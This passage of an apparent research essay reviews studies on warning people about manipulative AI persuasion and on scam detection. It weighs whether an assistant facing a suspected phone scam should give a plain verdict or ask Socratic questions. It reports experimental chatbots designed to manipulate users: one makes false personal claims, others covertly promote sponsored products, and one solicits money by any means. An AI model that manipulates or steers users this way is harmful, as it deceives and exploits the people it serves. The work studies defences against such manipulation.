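People can also spot manipulation and reasonably follow the advice anyway. If a chatbot claims to remember the smell of a Paris bakery, the claim is false but the bakery may still be good. This may explain why people flagged such claims more than any other tactic and still followed the suggestion 73 percent of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), in which people who correctly identified an assistant's steering still often chose the product it promoted.

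In the ebook experiment, making the chatbot's promotion subtler lowered both the detection score and the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The detection score is also an imperfect measure, since it reached only 35 percent even when "Sponsored" labels were visible. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of openly labelled promotion as bias.

Individual differences in the Watchdog experiment fit this pattern. People who did better on a separate test of telling real headlines from false ones flagged slightly more manipulative messages (correlation 0.19), but they were not detectably less likely to follow the AI (−0.07). People who trusted AI more were slightly more likely to follow it (0.22). The researchers measured trust after the tasks, so this correlation may partly reflect people reporting more trust because they had followed the AI.

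### More discerning, or only more resistant?

A warning that made people resist every AI equally would protect them from a dishonest AI but also make them ignore an honest one. Suppose an honest AI moves people 10 points towards the truth, a dishonest one moves them 10 points away, and eight in ten conversations are with honest AIs. On average, people move 6 points towards the truth. If a warning halves the effect of both, they move only 3, so they end up worse informed.

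None of these experiments directly compared true and false persuasion. Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so a smaller change in opinion was neither right nor wrong. They say future work should test whether warnings can reduce the influence of manipulative AI while preserving the benefits of accurate AI. The unchanged trust in AI doesn't answer that question, because someone could trust AI as much as before and still reject whatever it said in a conversation that came with a warning.

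Theories of persuasion allow for either outcome. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) say that people can resist a message by avoiding it, contesting it, processing it in a biased way or strengthening their existing view. They propose that people mostly contest a message when they worry about deception, and are more likely to process it in a biased way or strengthen their existing view when they don't want to change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found more counterarguing, which suggests that people were contesting the chatbot's case. That could improve their judgment if they found its weak points, but people can also contest accurate claims.

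The dialogues with conspiracy believers weakly suggest that warnings work less well against accurate arguments. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy fell almost as much as without the warning. If people can tell a well-supported correction from a one-sided political argument, a warning should weaken the correction less. But the topics and warnings also differed, and the conspiracy experiment could have missed a warning effect of a few points.

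Another experiment did include both honest and dishonest requests. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson in which people act as a language model in training, for instance by predicting the next word or choosing which of two answers would earn a higher reward. The lesson also covers how a model can persuade people by appealing to their emotions or tailoring its message to them. About half of the 274 American participants took the lesson, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots: one sought donations for a real charity, one tried to get money by any means for no stated cause, and one recommended hotels.

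The lesson lowered a chatbot's odds of success by 42 percent (interval 4 to 65 percent). The success rate was lower for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity, which looks more like general resistance than discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the dishonest chatbot ($43 against $61), which Fan and colleagues see as a sign that people responded differently to ethical and malicious requests. This evidence is weak because the amounts leave out everyone who refused, and few people paid the dishonest chatbot.

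AI Watchdog could provide a better test, because people also made choices after ordinary messages. If live warnings made them more discerning, they should have followed fewer manipulative suggestions but just as many ordinary ones. The published results cover only the manipulative suggestions. Even a good result would show how well people judge messages with help, since the tool chose which messages to flag.

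To test whether people keep the ability, researchers would have to bring them back weeks later to talk with both an honest AI and a dishonest one, without any warning. Orchinik and Rand measured people's views only in the session where they gave the warning, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who add that people may pay less attention to a disclosure once they have seen it many times. AI Watchdog's early briefings and Fan and colleagues' lesson came closer to teaching something people could use unaided, but people faced the persuasive chatbot in the same session, with the briefings or lesson still fresh in their minds.

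## Suspected scams and the case for an immediate verdict

People in the persuasion experiments risked being talked into a slightly worse hotel or a different opinion by a chatbot, but a scam victim can lose their savings and usually has very little time to think. If an assistant is fairly sure that a caller is a scammer, it should say so at once and leave any lesson for later. The evidence for this is indirect, but waiting can lead to a very large loss.

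### A caller with a safe account

Suppose a retired man gets a phone call from someone who claims to work in his bank's fraud department. The caller says criminals have got into the man's account, and he has ten minutes to move his $20,000 in savings to a "safe account". The caller also tells him to stay on the line and say nothing to branch staff, because one of them may be involved. While the caller talks, the man types all this into an AI assistant and asks what to do.

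An answer-giving assistant would tell him that this is very probably a scam and that he should hang up and call the number on his bank card. A Socratic assistant would ask him why a bank would need his help to protect money it already holds and why he can't have an hour to think about it.

These are good questions, and with time to think alone he might well work out the answer. But during the call, the caller can supply answers, such as that the hackers will empty the account within the hour or that the bank's own systems are no longer safe. He may also not know that banks don't ask customers to move money this way, and he can't learn that from the questions.

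During the call, the assistant should ask only questions whose answers could change its verdict. If the man has written only that his bank wants him to move some money, the assistant needs to know whether he rang the bank or the bank rang him. If the assistant has already reached a verdict, asking him why the deadline is so short only delays giving it.

### When a lesson is worth the risk

Defenders of Socratic questioning can reply that the man will get other calls, and that he won't always have an assistant open. If working through this call makes him better at spotting the next one, we can weigh that benefit against the extra risk to his savings. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

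| | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chance that the call is a scam | 90% |
| Sum at risk | $20,000 |
| Chance that he refuses a scammer after a verdict | 90% |
| Chance that he refuses a scammer after questions only | 60% |
| Later scams that he meets without the assistant | 3 |
| Sum at risk in each later scam | $5,000 |
| Improvement in his chance of refusing each one, thanks to the questions | 10 points |

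With a verdict, his expected loss on this call is 0.9 × 0.1 × $20,000, or $1,800. With questions only, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × $20,000, or $7,200. The questions therefore cost him $5,400 on average. What he learns from them saves him 3 × 0.1 × $5,000 later, or $1,500, so the verdict leaves him $3,900 better off on average.

In general, questions are worth the risk only if

*later scams × improvement × sum at risk in each > chance of a scam now × gap in refusal rates × sum at risk now*

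If we change one assumption at a time, the balance tips towards questions when:

- he will meet at least 11 later scams instead of three;
- the sum at risk now is below about $5,600;
- the verdict makes him less than about 8 points more likely to refuse;
- the chance that this call is a scam is below 25 percent.

So the urgency objection doesn't apply to every doubtful message. If he were considering a $30 lamp from a suspicious online seller and had all evening to decide, asking questions would cost about $8 by the same formula, a small price for the lesson. If the assistant thought there was only a one in four chance of a scam, it could tell him that and still suggest ringing the bank.

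The calculation leaves out false alarms, but they matter little here. If the caller really did work for the bank, the man would lose only ten minutes by hanging up and ringing back. A false alarm would matter much more if he were about to miss the deadline for buying a house.

It also overstates the case for asking questions, because it assumes he can learn only during the call. Suppose the assistant gives its verdict now and goes over the call with him tomorrow, and this improves his chances by 8 points instead of 10. Waiting until tomorrow then costs him only $300 of the lesson's value per later scam. He would have to expect more than 54 later scams for the better lesson to be worth risking the $20,000.

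### How sure an assistant can be

The 90 percent in the example is an assumption, but recent detectors suggest it is plausible. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that follows a text conversation. It keeps a running summary, checks whether phone numbers and links match the organisation the sender claims to represent, and analyses the conversation more often as it becomes more suspicious.

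The researchers tested the system on 278 conversations. It caught 126 of the 128 scams, on average by about the fifth message, and wrongly flagged four of the 150 harmless conversations, or 2.7 percent. Most of the harmless ones were everyday dialogues that looked nothing like a scam, so the researchers also wrote 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, such as a real fraud alert from a bank. The system flagged five of those, or 6.6 percent, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 14.5 percent.

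How reliable a warning is still depends on how common scams are. If half of 1,000 suspicious-looking conversations were scams, then at the published rates the system would flag 492 scams and 33 harmless conversations, so about 94 percent of its warnings would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 were scams, it would flag nearly all 10 but also 65 harmless conversations, and only about 13 percent of its warnings would be right. The first case probably fits conversations in which a stranger wants someone's savings moved within minutes, but probably not wrong-number texts, on which the system also made the most mistakes.

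People do worse than this on their own. When Adnan and colleagues showed 12 conversations to 100 people, participants recognised 74 percent of the scams but only 50 percent of the harmless conversations, counting "not sure" as a wrong answer. When asked what they would do under pressure to pay quickly or keep a secret, 17 chose something risky, and they had judged the conversations about as accurately as everyone else. So recognising a scam may not be enough to keep someone from paying, though 17 people is a small group.

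All of these were text conversations. An assistant listening to a phone call would also have to transcribe speech, which this system has not been shown to do.

### Whether people act on a verdict

A verdict is useful only if people act on it. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested two kinds of help with 78 people, who read conversations, half of them scams, and decided whether one of the speakers was a scammer.

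The first kind of help combined a risk score with a prediction of what a scammer would write next. If the next message matches the prediction, the reader has evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. In the phone call, an assistant could tell the man that the caller will probably forbid him to hang up, and he could see whether that happened. The second kind was a written verdict with reasons, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced for a different set of conversations.

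| | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|
| **Score and predicted reply** | | |
| Scams | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Genuine conversations | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| All | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| **Written verdict with reasons** | | |
| Scams | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Genuine conversations | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| All | 95.1% | 93.5% |

The score and predictions helped, while the written verdict made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against verdicts, because people who had no help already got 95 percent of the second set right, which left little room for improvement. The score was also a kind of verdict, but nobody saw it without the predictions, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

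Nearly nine tenths of the improvement in recognising scams came from a single fake job offer. People without help spotted it 64 percent of the time and people with help 95 percent. The two groups differed in age and background, and adjusting for this reduces the gain from 31 points to 23. The researchers also set the scores by hand, so the scores were always right, and based the predictions on what the scammer actually wrote next, whereas a working system would make mistakes.

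Tan and colleagues also report a "troubling paradox" in which the young people who most need help with job scams value it least. There is almost no evidence for this. The margins of error in their tables imply that the group with AI help contained only one person under 25.

The 30-point gap assumed for the phone call is about the size of the gain on the fake job offer. If the verdict made him only 8.8 points more likely to refuse, the average gain across the four scams, its advantage would fall to $1,584, barely more than the $1,500 lesson. But that gain was measured against no help at all, and the participants were reading at their own pace with no money at stake. We can't tell from either gain how a frightened man would respond to questions.

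Adnan and colleagues came closer to measuring what people do. In their study, 45 people went through conversations with the detector, which gave 270 scam warnings. People chose a safe action after 87 percent of the warnings and carried on with the conversation after 7 percent. In the 33 cases where they disagreed with the warning, they chose a safe action 67 percent of the time and carried on 21 percent of the time. Some of them would have acted safely anyway, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many.

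The timing matters more for the phone call. These people correctly identified 116 scams, but they recognised 69 percent of them only after the detector had. An assistant that waits for the user to recognise a scam would often give the scammer more time to talk.

Some people won't believe the verdict. Tan and colleagues cite cases in which bank staff tried and failed to stop customers sending money to probable scammers. They suggest that victims form an early belief that the other person is genuine and then interpret everything in light of it. A question may persuade them when the verdict hasn't. If the man insists that the caller is honest, the assistant could ask what harm it would do to ring the bank on a number he already has. It should give its verdict first, so that he knows what it thinks and why it is asking.

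### Two charges of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Critics can accuse an assistant of it for saying too little as well as for doing too much.

The man asked what to do. If the assistant knows what it would advise but withholds it so that he can practise, it is teaching him without his consent. Unlike someone offered a boost, he can't decline, because he doesn't know he is getting a lesson, and he would bear the loss if it failed. We would think badly of a doctor who could see that a mole was dangerous but quizzed the patient about its edges instead of telling her.

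When someone on a suspicious call asks whether it is a scam, a verdict with a short reason adds to what they know and leaves the decision with them. Some may find a verdict more paternalistic than questions because it tells an adult what to think, but the person asked for it and can ignore it. Asking questions instead respects their judgment only if they prefer that to an answer, and few people would during such a call.

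Blocking the payment, by contrast, takes the decision away from him. Singapore allows this under its Protection from Scams Act, which came into force in July 2025. Police can order banks to restrict a person's accounts if they reasonably believe that he is about to send money to a scammer and needs the protection. An order can stop transfers, cash withdrawals and new borrowing. It lasts for up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. The government describes it as a last resort for people who still trust the scammer after the police and others have tried to persuade them otherwise. The person can ask for access to money to live on, and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

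The best defence of such a law is that the victim wants to keep his savings safe, and the transfer would do the opposite. John Stuart Mill made this point in *On Liberty* (1859) with the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, Mill would warn the man and let him decide.

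Singapore's orders fit this example imperfectly, because the police have had time to warn the person and he has rejected the warning. He still doesn't want to give his money to a thief, so the defence still holds, but only if the police are right about who would receive it. If they were right 94 percent of the time, like the detector's warnings in the example above, six orders in every hundred would freeze the accounts of someone with an honest business partner or a real girlfriend abroad.

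A mistaken verdict does little harm if the person can ignore it, but he may lose a deal or a relationship if someone wrongly blocks his payment. Anyone who blocks a payment should therefore have much better evidence than an assistant needs to say "this looks like a scam". An assistant that can only talk doesn't have to decide whether to block a payment, but one with access to his bank account would.

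An order also doesn't change the person's mind, but it gives police and relatives a month or more to keep trying, which may be enough. If they fail, the person may send the money as soon as the order ends. Even if they convince him that this scammer is lying, he may believe the next one.

### Agreeing in advance and learning afterwards

Much of the paternalism disappears if people choose beforehand. When the man first sets up the assistant, it could ask whether he wants practice at spotting scams, and whether he wants a plain verdict whenever real money is at risk. He could also ask his bank to hold any transfer above $5,000 for a day. The hold would give a decision he made calmly priority over one a stranger rushed him into. A scammer might talk him into cancelling the hold, so cancelling it should also take a day.

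Someone who agrees to Socratic lessons probably has homework or headlines in mind, and wouldn't expect the assistant to stay silent while he lost his savings to a scam. The assistant should assume he hasn't consented to that unless he has clearly asked for it.

The teaching can then wait until the money is safe. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tried one way of doing it with 144 people aged 50 and over in China. Everyone first read about common tactics in financial and health scams, such as promising high returns without risk. A control group stopped there. The others went on to one of three roles:

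- *experiencer*: they chatted with GPT-4o, which played a scammer;
- *helper*: they advised GPT-4o, which played someone about to fall for a scam and kept asking them for help;
- *observer*: they read a conversation between a scammer and a victim.

They then read new scam conversations and identified the tactics in each, choosing from a list of six. Helpers and experiencers did better than the control group, but observers did not do detectably better. The helper role is close to Socratic teaching because the AI asks questions and the person has to explain, but nobody's money is at risk.

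The chats with the pretend scammer also show why a live scam is a poor time to teach. Only 35 percent of them covered all three tactics in the lesson, compared with 90 percent of the chats with the pretend victim. Most of the difference arose because people showed no interest in the scammer's offer or left, which is the right response to a real scammer but also ended the lesson.

About a month later, 84 people came back for another test, and Deng and colleagues found no difference between the groups. The trained groups scored about the same as before, so they had not clearly forgotten anything, and the control group's scores had risen slightly, which could be chance. With only 17 to 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a lasting benefit, but it gives no evidence of one. The calculation for the phone call assumed that the questions' benefit would last through three later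 scams, which may be generous.

The tests also contained only scams, so they can't show whether people became better at telling scams from honest offers. *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) tested this with 106 younger and 108 older American adults. Each person judged 24 emails, half of them scams, received one of two kinds of training or none, and then judged 24 more.

| | Scams recognised, before and after | Legitimate emails recognised, before and after |
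|---|---|---|
| No training | 70%, 67% | 65%, 63% |
| Read a list of warning signs | 74%, 80% | 60%, 54% |
| Read the list and practised finding the signs | 70%, 81% | 59%, 46% |

People who practised caught more scams but rejected more than half of the legitimate emails. Their ability to tell the two apart did not improve in either age group. They became more suspicious, and their confidence in their answers rose from 7.3 to 7.7 on a ten-point scale.

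Alberts and colleagues think the extra caution may still protect people. They are probably right about the phone call, since someone who wrongly suspects his bank can ring it and find out. Such caution is riskier with email, where a person who distrusts everything may delete a real warning about his account. One likely cause of the caution is that all three practice emails were scams. An assistant that goes over the call with the man the next day should therefore include some genuine bank calls, so he learns what they sound like.

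None of these studies compared a verdict with questions, and none tested people during a real scam. Tan and colleagues suggest adding guided questions to their system, because users might rely on the score without reading the conversation. A trial with live scams would be hard to justify, since researchers would have to withhold a warning from someone about to lose money. They could instead recruit volunteers who agree to receive a few test calls over several months, some from actors playing scammers and some from actors playing real bank staff. An assistant would give some volunteers a verdict, ask others questions, and give a third group a verdict followed by a lesson the next day. The researchers would record how quickly each person hung up on the scammers and whether they also hung up on the bank, then call everyone again a month later, when they had no assistant to ask.
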